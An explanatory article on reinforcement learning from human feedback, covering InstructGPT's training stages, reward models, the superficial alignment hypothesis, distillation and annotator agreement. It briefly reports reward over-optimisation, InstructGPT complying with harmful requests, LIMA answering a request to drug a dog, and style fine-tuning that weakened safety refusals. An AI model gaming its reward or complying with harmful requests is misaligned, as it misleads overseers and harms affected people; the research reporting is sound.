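# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it shapes a model's behaviour, and why the result is hard to reproduce

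## How a text predictor is trained into a chat assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a machine-learning system on people's judgments about which of its outputs are better. Its best-known use is in chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These assistants are built from a language model, a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train the network on an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, to produce a base model, and apply RLHF afterwards. In its early form, RLHF took a small fraction of the computing power used to train the base model, but it strongly affects what users notice, including whether the assistant answers at all, how warm or curt it is, and what it refuses.

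A single prompt can show the difference between a text predictor and an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's base model, a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. Instead of writing a story, GPT-3 replied with three more story requests, none of which mentioned a frog. They were about a child curious about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant era, and a schoolchild with a time-travelling imaginary friend. InstructGPT, a version of the same network with further training, began the story with a frog who was lost and exhausted and had only one goal in mind. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the contrast, but they did not select among the outputs.

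GPT-3 was not malfunctioning. A web page that opens with one writing exercise may well go on to another, and the base model's entire training consisted of predicting pages like that. In symbols, training lowers this quantity:

loss = −Σₜ log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the t-th token of a text, and π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave it based on the earlier tokens. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the token that came next, whether or not the continuation is helpful. A base model can often answer a question, but it does not do so by default. Fortune (2022) gave the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, which GPT-3 might well follow with more phrases of the same kind. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-3 responded to a question about a piece of code by printing four multiple-choice options, though they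 note that it answered that question about half the time. A well-chosen prefix of worked examples also improved its results a good deal.

### The three stages in InstructGPT

InstructGPT is the standard worked example of RLHF, partly because OpenAI later said that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, as annotators. The annotators wrote some of the prompts, and the rest came from customers who had typed them into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside the network).

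| Stage | Training prompts from contractors | Training prompts from customers | What the annotators added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The training items in the first row are a little less varied than they appear. Contractors often wrote one general instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made several training items from it by sampling different sets of those examples.

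**Supervised fine-tuning.** This stage takes the base model and a set of demonstrations (prompts with example answers), and its output is a model that answers. The objective is the next-token loss again, now over the tokens of the answer y to a prompt x:

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The mathematics therefore stays the same, and only the text changes. After the model has trained on enough documents in which an answer follows a question, an answer becomes the likely continuation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) includes an exercise in which the reader can watch this happen. Before this training, a base model with about one billion parameters rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops when it has finished.

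**The reward model.** A demonstration shows one acceptable answer, but not which other answers would be nearly as good and which would be terrible. Comparisons provide that information. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine, so the 33,207 prompts must have yielded between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped the ties.

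The reward model is itself a language model, except that its last layer produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and an answer. To connect scores with choices, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests:

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores mean a coin flip. A gap of one point means that the first answer should win 73% of the time, two points 88%, three points 95%. If y₁ is the answer that the annotator actually chose, the loss for that pair is:

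loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

This stage uses the annotators' comparisons to train a scoring function that makes their recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted it so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored zero on average. More importantly, the "right answer" here is the judgment of particular people, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

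The researchers used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for assistants of every size. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable, and the next stage would have required much more computation.

**Reinforcement learning.** In the last stage no annotator is involved. The model from supervised fine-tuning becomes the policy, which is the usual word in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions; here an action is a whole answer, and the policy is a probability distribution over answers. The training program draws a prompt, samples an answer from the policy, gets a score from the reward model, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Then it draws another prompt. The objective is to maximise:

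E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward over prompts and sampled answers. In the second term, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. This stage uses prompts, a reward model and a starting policy to produce the finished assistant, by training the policy to get the highest reward it can without moving far from π₀.

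The penalty is there because the reward model is a stand-in. Its training covered a limited range of answers, and a policy under pressure to raise the score can drift into text that the reward model rates highly and people dislike, which is over-optimisation. The setting β fixes the price of drifting. InstructGPT's was 0.02, so an answer that the policy has made ten times as likely as before costs 0.02 × ln 10, or about 0.046 reward points. That is cheap, compared with the one-point gap that corresponds to a 73% preference. (What kind of policy wins under this objective has an exact solution, which comes up with the reinforcement learning stage later.)

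Ouyang and colleagues updated the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far any single update can push the probability of a sampled token. They ran it for 256,000 sampled answers, roughly eight per prompt. PPO alone made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, so they mixed in ordinary next-token updates on GPT-3's original training data. The name InstructGPT normally refers to this mixed version. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a later alternative, DPO, which drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop and trains the policy directly on the comparisons with a simple classification-style loss.

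Annotators preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points), and to those of GPT-3 prompted with a prefix of examples 71% of the time (±4 points). They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. Each step contributed to the improvement, with plain GPT-3 ranked lowest, followed by GPT-3 with the prefix, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning.

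This test may have favoured InstructGPT, since the judges were mostly the people whose preferences had trained the model, and the prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT versions. Ouyang and colleagues checked for both problems. A separate group of contractors, none of whom had produced training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 gave similar results. I see no good reason to doubt that people like these preferred it. But the 85% measures preference, and an answer that people like can still be wrong. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories.

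These steps took little computation compared with training GPT-3. The final training of the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), accordingly described the training as something that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had.

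### Where the method came from

RLHF was used on Atari games and simulated robots before it was used on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour and choose the one they preferred. The system learned a reward function from those choices instead of using the game's score. This required feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to train some complex new behaviours. The method was appealing for tasks where people can recognise what they want but cannot write a formula for it.

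Ziegler and colleagues applied RLHF to language models in 2019. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) then used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. That work already had nearly all the components of InstructGPT: a supervised model, a reward model trained on human choices between two summaries, PPO, and a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the supervised model. InstructGPT mainly added breadth, with one model for stories, questions, rewriting, classification and the other kinds of requests customers had submitted.

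Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used a somewhat different method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help with a task and chose the better of two replies; in the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply. The team retrained its reward models and policies about once a week and sent the new versions back to the crowdworkers for fresh comparisons. Instead of written demonstrations, the team used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a fixed introductory prompt preceded every conversation.

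The first of the three stages, fine-tuning on example answers, is not strictly necessary. Bai and colleagues thought the only essential steps were collecting feedback, modelling preferences and running reinforcement learning. But according to Lambert, modern models trained with RLHF always go through fine-tuning first.

### What is still RLHF in 2026

In early 2023, people used "RLHF" more or less as a name for everything that happens to a model after the base stage. This is now called post-training, and RLHF is one part of it. Lambert divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (RLHF, DPO and their relatives), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last uses a program, rather than anyone's preferences, to check the output, for example whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code runs as it should.

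Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024 along with its training recipe, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, compared with 13,000 for InstructGPT. Other language models generated most of Tülu 3's examples. The next stage used about a million preference pairs, and a short run of reinforcement learning followed on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model known for its long written-out reasoning, combines automatic checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. AI judges now make many of the comparisons that used to need a human annotator.

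In several of the newest recipes, developers train a set of specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match the specialists on text that the final model has generated. Lambert counts nine such specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. The amount of computation has also grown. The reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for its base model. Lambert reports that single experiments on how to scale this kind of training can now use 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that scale, the later stages probably do more than "unlock" abilities the base model already has, at least in mathematics and code.

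The term RLHF still applies to the part of training driven by judgments that one answer is better than another. Lambert describes its subject matter as largely style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. It covers tone, length, formatting, how much sympathy to offer someone panicking about a presentation, and often when to decline a request. If an AI judge makes the comparison, "human feedback" is a loose description, but the Bradley-Terry loss is the same, and most people in the field still use the old name. The developers of the leading commercial models do not publish full recipes, so the detailed picture comes mainly from developers who do, and the mix of training methods behind ChatGPT or Claude could be quite different.

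### Three meanings of "reproduce"

When people say that the results of RLHF are hard to reproduce, they can mean at least three different things.

One is an **exact copy**, where training again gives the same weights, bit for bit. This requires the same data, code, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the data and which answers the policy samples). Even then the weights may differ, because computers round after each addition and large clusters of processors do not always add in the same order. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if 0.1 and 0.2 are added first, and to 0.6 if 0.2 and 0.3 are. Such an error is normally harmless, but in reinforcement learning it can change which token is sampled, and the policy then learns from a different answer.

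The second is a **rerun** that behaves like the original. The same team uses the same data, code and settings with a new random seed. The weights will differ, but that doesn't matter if a user can't tell the two models apart. Whether a user can depends on what they compare, because two models can have the same average on a benchmark and still give opposite answers to a particular question. Lambert mentions that developers need to train with multiple seeds in post-training to get the best final model, which suggests that results vary from seed to seed.

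In a **rebuild**, an independent team tries to make the same system from published information. The InstructGPT paper gives the learning rates, batch sizes, β and the size of every dataset. It also includes details that no outsider would have guessed. The final reward model started from a copy of GPT-3 already fine-tuned on nine public datasets, "mostly for historical reasons" (other starting points gave similar results). The instructions to the contractors changed during the project. A footnote in OpenAI's announcement says that the versions customers were using were trained on the same human feedback but with "a similar but slightly different training method", so a team that followed the paper exactly would have built a model similar but not identical to the product.

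A training process can be reproducible in one of these senses but not in another. A company's recipe can give nearly the same assistant on every rerun, yet outsiders can't rebuild it because the company has kept the recipe secret. Two runs can also produce models that differ in every weight but that users can't tell apart. Lambert uses "reproduce" in two senses. He is referring to unstable results when he warns that published results in the field are "often noisy and hard to reproduce across multiple settings". Earlier, he is referring to secrecy when he describes open research groups "struggling to reproduce or even know of basic closed techniques".

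## What the base model and the written demonstrations settle

Developers choose a base model and a set of demonstrations before any annotator compares two answers. The base model supplies facts, languages and a wide range of voices, because its training text includes textbooks, forum arguments, comedy routines and customer-service emails. Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations then makes one of those voices the default. On one influential view, these two choices determine nearly all of the final model's behaviour, and the base model accounts for most of it.

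### The case that alignment is superficial

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called this view the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in base training, and alignment (their word for the training that follows) only teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small number of demonstrations should be enough. They fine-tuned LLaMa, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, without comparisons, a reward model or reinforcement learning.

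Most of the demonstrations came from the web: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The team took another 50 from an existing collection of language tasks and wrote the last 200 answers themselves. They wanted varied questions but uniform answers, so they threw out Stack Exchange answers written in the first person, replaced wikiHow's usual "This article..." with "The following answer...", and often began their own answers by acknowledging the question.

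Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with commercial assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. Adding 30 conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%. In tests on a smaller model, with ChatGPT as the grader, training on up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not improve the model's replies, but training on better-quality answers did.

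LIMA could also use voices that the demonstrations lacked. Asked for a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin about a Californian power company, it wrote one that included a complaint about the chief executive's second yacht. No training example resembled that task, so the voice must have come from the base model. LIMA also answered in the voice of a forum member who had personally sedated dogs when a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog. Only 13 of the 1,000 demonstrations dealt with malicious or toxic requests, and LIMA responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

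A second line of evidence came from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, who compared base and tuned models token by token. They gave a question q to the tuned model and recorded its answer o, taking the most probable token each time. Then, for each position t, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and looked up one number:

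rank of oₜ under π_base( · | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

A rank of 1 means the base model would have chosen the same token. The researchers counted a token as "shifted" if its rank was worse than 3. Across 1,000 prompts, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens had rank 1 and 92.2% were in the top three. Two other pairs of models also had few shifted tokens. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "Remember", whereas the words that carried the facts were mostly unshifted. The base and chat models also differed more at the beginning of an answer than later.

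This design helps the base model considerably, because at every position it continues text that the tuned model has written. If the agreement were spread evenly and independently over the answer, a base model generating on its own would match the first ten tokens only about 8% of the time (0.777¹⁰), and the actual disagreements cluster near the start. One shifted token can also determine everything after it. If an answer opens with "sorry", both models will probably continue with a refusal, and the comparison will count nearly all of that refusal as unshifted.

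The numbers do support the narrower claim that a base model can continue in an assistant's voice once something has started it off. Lin and colleagues tested this with a fixed prompt containing instructions and three carefully styled examples. With this prompt and no change to the weights, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-2 70B matched or beat the officially tuned versions on the researchers' own test set. Fine-tuning makes the model use the assistant's voice by default, without such a prompt.

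### Objections and newer tests

Much of this evidence depends on someone's preference between two answers, and judges can prefer an answer for the same surface qualities that a few demonstrations teach. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The LIMA version got 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems right, and the GSM8K version got 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's answers to those same problems 84.4% of the time.

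They also sorted the models' mistakes by type, again using GPT-4o as the judge. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500. Across mathematics, coding and other tasks, accuracy rose as a power of the number of examples, without the early plateau that the hypothesis predicts.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, defined superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain through changes to its final layer alone, which turns internal activity into token probabilities. Such changes were enough to match the tuned model on safety and toxicity, but they left a gap on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

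Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition that both sides could measure. Let θ be the model's weights, T a task and δ a target score. Then:

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, this length is small once the program has access to a base model. The program can be a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small file of extra weights. Its length includes the script and everything stored in it, but not the model or standard software libraries. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so every measured length is an upper bound.

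Some of the programs are very short. One of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or a short paragraph of text) raised the 32-billion-parameter base model Olmo3's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. None of the base models in the study scored above 30% without adaptation. A program of similar size raised the smaller Olmo3's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

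Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to the critics that reaching a high score may take far more information than reaching a fairly good one, which is why their definition includes the target δ. But their own measurements suggest that later training also adds something, so a version of the objection about reasoning still stands. The best GSM8K score they could get was 58.4% from the base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, and 82.8% from the post-trained version. Post-training had included the GSM8K training problems, so some of the gain may come from practice on very similar problems.

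A small amount of information can still make a large difference to users. For example, whether an assistant answers or refuses a question is a single bit. The bit-counting result fits well with the idea that demonstrations mainly select among things the base model can already do, but it gives no reason to think the selection is unimportant or affects only tone. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a released assistant on 1,000 examples in a single style also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests phrased in that style.

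Demonstrations can change how a model works through a problem while its test scores stay flat. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned released reasoning models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on about 118,000 Greek examples. Before the training, none of 1,000 written chains of reasoning was in Greek, even when the question was. Afterwards, about 98% were in the language of the question, so a Greek speaker could read the reasoning on Greek questions. Accuracy on their Greek test barely changed, and changing only the random seed affected it more.

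### Whose manner the demonstrations carry

If a few hundred examples can set a model's manner, it matters who wrote them. InstructGPT's contractors, LIMA's research team and the model-written examples in Tülu 3 all supplied a manner along with the content. Finished assistants are easy to tell apart. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that was right 97% of the time when identifying which of five commercial assistants had written a text, where guessing would give 20%. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to the text" and used less bold type and fewer headings. With every word masked and only the formatting left, the classifier was still right 73% of the time. For base models, formatting alone gave 38.5%, not far above the 25% from guessing, which suggests that most of these formatting habits arise after base training.

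The same study includes a controlled test of where a model's manner comes from. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. The classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. They then trained two copies of a single base model, Qwen 2.5 7B, one on the outputs of the Llama assistant and the other on those of the Gemma assistant. The classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. At least for models of this size, the source of the demonstrations influenced recognisable manner more than the base model did.

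Developers have often taken demonstrations from a competitor's assistant because this is far cheaper than hiring writers. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined what the student learns. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's. They used a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt as a rough upper limit on how well a student could do.

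| Compared with a ChatGPT answer to the same prompt | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens of imitation data | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a list when ChatGPT's answer has one | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's answer has one | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

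Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. The model had learned to sound authoritative without learning more facts. It had also picked up some of ChatGPT's tendency to decline requests. Training instead on ChatGPT outputs written to resemble the test questions raised the score to 27, so demonstrations can improve factual answers in a narrow area that they cover well.

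Some of the habits that student models inherit are easy to see. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the phrase "Let's solve this step by step" in 66 of 200 answers to mathematics questions, while a Llama model used numbered "Step" headings in all 200. A developer who trains a student model on such answers passes on these habits too, unless they prompt the teacher to avoid them or filter them out.

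Subtler patterns can survive much more training. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced each word in a model's answers with its part of speech, counted short sequences of these labels, and measured which candidate teacher's patterns were unusually similar to the model's. They tested 12 public models that other groups had made by further training models taught on DeepSeek R1's outputs, in most cases without new R1 outputs. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, on both mathematics and conversation prompts, and correctly ruled it out for the two original base models. Preference training and reinforcement learning had not erased the sentence patterns that the demonstrations introduced.

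The resemblance is only partial, though. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that a classifier could still readily distinguish students from their teachers, almost perfectly for one Mistral pair. A student can resemble its teacher enough for an investigator to pick the teacher from a list of candidates, and still have a recognisable style of its own.

### When a model names the wrong maker

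The most obvious sign of borrowed demonstrations is an assistant that gives another company's name as its own. If the demonstrations include a conversation in which ChatGPT introduces itself, next-token training makes the model more likely to introduce itself the same way. Developers can counter this by adding their own demonstrations. The Greek training set, for instance, included 50 examples about the model's identity.

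When a model claims to be another system, that is weaker evidence that it was trained on the other system's outputs than it looks. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, used prompts designed to get past models' usual self-descriptions and counted how often each model claimed to be some other known system. The rate was 25% for DeepSeek-V3, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never made suspicious claims. But the rate fell from 21% in the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B to 0.1% in the tuned version, and from 29% to 8% for Llama 3.1 70B. A base model has not yet been trained on assistant demonstrations, so its false claims must come from its original training text, which may well contain ChatGPT conversations posted online. In these models, later training mostly removed the wrong name. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, also found that most of the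 models they tested could be inconsistent about their identity to some extent, so the problem has outlasted the models of 2024.

Companies whose outputs others copy now forbid using those outputs to train competing models. Some developers disclose the practice anyway. For example, Jang and colleagues note that the Allen Institute used GPT-4o responses to fine-tune OLMo 2. When a developer doesn't disclose it, part of an assistant's manner may come from a company that had no say in its training and keeps its own training methods secret.

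### Why the starting point limits reinforcement learning

The model that comes out of supervised fine-tuning is also the policy with which reinforcement learning begins. (The reward model usually starts from a language model too, and can inherit leanings from it.) In its simplest form, the reinforcement learning update is the average of this quantity over answers y that the policy has sampled:

r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

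The second factor is the change in weights that would make the answer y more likely, and the reward determines how strongly to push in that direction. PPO adds refinements, but it also learns from sampled answers. An excellent answer that the policy never samples gets no score, so it contributes nothing to training. A low score can push the policy away from a bad answer, but it doesn't identify a better unseen one.

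InstructGPT sampled 256,000 answers during training. If a desirable kind of answer had a probability of 1 in 10,000 on every prompt, it would appear about 26 times, and training could reinforce it. At 1 in 100 million, it would have only about a 0.3% chance of appearing even once. InstructGPT's KL penalty was too small to stop the policy from learning such an answer, but the policy would almost certainly never sample it.

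The Greek experiment fits this account. Before fine-tuning, none of 1,000 samples reasoned in Greek, so a reward for doing so would have had nothing to reinforce. Demonstrations made Greek reasoning the norm, but they also led the model to ignore the requested format in 24% of its answers. The rest followed the format, so reinforcement learning had plenty of good examples to work with, and it cut the failures to 2.5%. That stage rewarded only correct answers, and the rate of Greek reasoning stayed at 98.2%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did not report trying to produce Greek reasoning by reinforcement learning alone, which would have been the direct test.

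The limit applies to each update, but it can shift over a long run. Once training has made a rare answer common, the policy may start to sample variations on it. All prompts also share the same weights, so a habit reinforced on easy questions can spread to hard ones where the policy had never shown it. With enough computation, the policy could become very different from what it was at the start. But it changes through the answers it samples along the way, and the base model and the demonstrations determine which answers it samples at first.

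## How annotators and their instructions shape the preference data

Reinforcement learning can only work with answers that the policy produces, and people's comparisons determine which of those become more common. The dataset usually records only which of two answers to a prompt the annotator preferred. Before any comparison is recorded, the developer has chosen whom to hire, what to tell them, which answers to show them, and what to do when they call a tie or disagree. OpenAI and Anthropic made these choices quite differently in their 2022 projects, and both published their procedures.

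### Who compares the answers, and on what instructions

For InstructGPT, OpenAI looked for contractors whose judgments were close to those of its own researchers. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive text, rank model outputs and write answers to delicate prompts. They compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the written answers from 1 to 7, with rough cutoffs of 75% agreement and a grade of 6. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates for which cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors later answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

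The contractors worked from written guidelines and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's published guidelines, which it used for the final evaluations, define helpful, truthful and harmless answers with examples. A helpful answer, for instance, doesn't ramble or assume that "football" means the American game. When these criteria conflict, truthfulness and harmlessness normally outweigh helpfulness. However, contractors should prefer the more helpful answer if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something high-stakes such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they should choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

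The researchers who trained InstructGPT told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data. They did not settle when a model should refuse a request, leaving that to later work, and InstructGPT mostly did what users asked, even when it was harmful. When prompted to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

The guidelines may also have had the smaller effect of making InstructGPT hedge. When Ouyang and colleagues asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately because too many factors were involved. They had told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect that the reward model learned from those choices to score hedged answers higher. They did not test this separately, and they say that the effect of different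 instructions on a model's behaviour needs more study.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They started with US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and reviewed the most prolific, about 20 people who had produced some 80% of the data. They kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, expecting good writers to be good judges too, and did not select for agreement with the researchers. Later they added workers from Upwork after similarly light vetting. One firm instruction was that "lying isn't helpful", but the team did not expect workers to check facts, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

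A few dozen people therefore supplied most of the judgments in each project. Some recent evaluations have used far larger groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, sorted by location, age, ethnicity and politics, to compare 28 finished models.

### From a choice to a training example

The annotator can only choose among the answers on the screen. InstructGPT's contractors mostly ranked outputs from models whose only fine-tuning was supervised, and some from PPO models. Anthropic's workers chose between two replies at every turn of a conversation. For part of the data, an earlier reward model had already selected each reply as the best of several candidates, typically 16. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that the chosen answer needs only to be better than the alternatives, so it may still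 be wrong. He also reports that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, because different models have different writing patterns.

The preference data also depends on who wrote the prompts. Anthropic's workers wrote their own, so they knew what they wanted, but they may also have favoured replies that agreed with them. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged replies to customers' prompts and had to guess what the customer wanted. Lambert lists whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the replies as an open question.

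The question annotators answer can affect the preference data even more than who they are. Reward models trained mainly on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on its harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. A refusal is often less harmful but also less helpful than the alternative, so annotators can rank the same two responses in opposite orders depending on which quality they are asked to judge.

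Next, the developer reduces the annotator's opinion to a form the training program can use. Anthropic's interface had an eight-point scale, with no midpoint, from strong preference for one reply to strong preference for the other. The team discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. OpenAI had encouraged its contractors to record ties but later dropped them. If 80 of 100 people call two answers a tie, 12 prefer A and 8 prefer B, dropping the ties leaves A winning 60% of the time. The percentage would be the same if all 100 had a strong preference and 60 of them chose A.

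Only one contractor judged the outputs in most InstructGPT comparisons, because a second judgment would have cost more. One person's choice doesn't show whether other people would have chosen differently, so the reward model has to estimate that from other annotators' choices on similar prompts.

The annotators and their instructions can also change while a dataset is growing. Bai and colleagues note that their group of workers changed during the project and probably improved in quality. According to Lambert, a small commercial contract for comparisons costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with a delivery each week. The buyer and the vendor use the first weeks to calibrate the work, and the buyer usually has to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

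### What the agreement rates mean

InstructGPT's training contractors, who had been screened for agreement with the researchers, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A second group from the same vendors, who had not been screened, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3). Screening therefore did not produce an unusually unanimous group. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time (±4), so expertise did not eliminate disagreement either.

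Anthropic's figure, about 63%, instead measures agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. It is based on only about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected were unrepresentative because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set. The two papers' figures therefore can't be used to tell which company's annotators were more consistent.

An average agreement rate can describe very different datasets. If a share p of annotators would choose answer A, then two annotators picked at random agree with this probability:

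P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 72.6% would result if every comparison split the annotators about 84 to 16, or if they were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly divided on the other 55%. Every comparison has a clear favourite in the first case, but more than half have none in the second, and the recorded winner of those depends on which annotator happened to see them.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on any reward model's accuracy. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual annotator about 84% of the time in the first dataset and 73% in the second. If annotators are interchangeable and agree 72.6% of the time, the limit always lies between those two figures. OpenAI's reward models reached 72.4% on the contractors whose labels were used to train them. Some of the remaining errors were probably unavoidable, because the contractors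 disagreed with each other.

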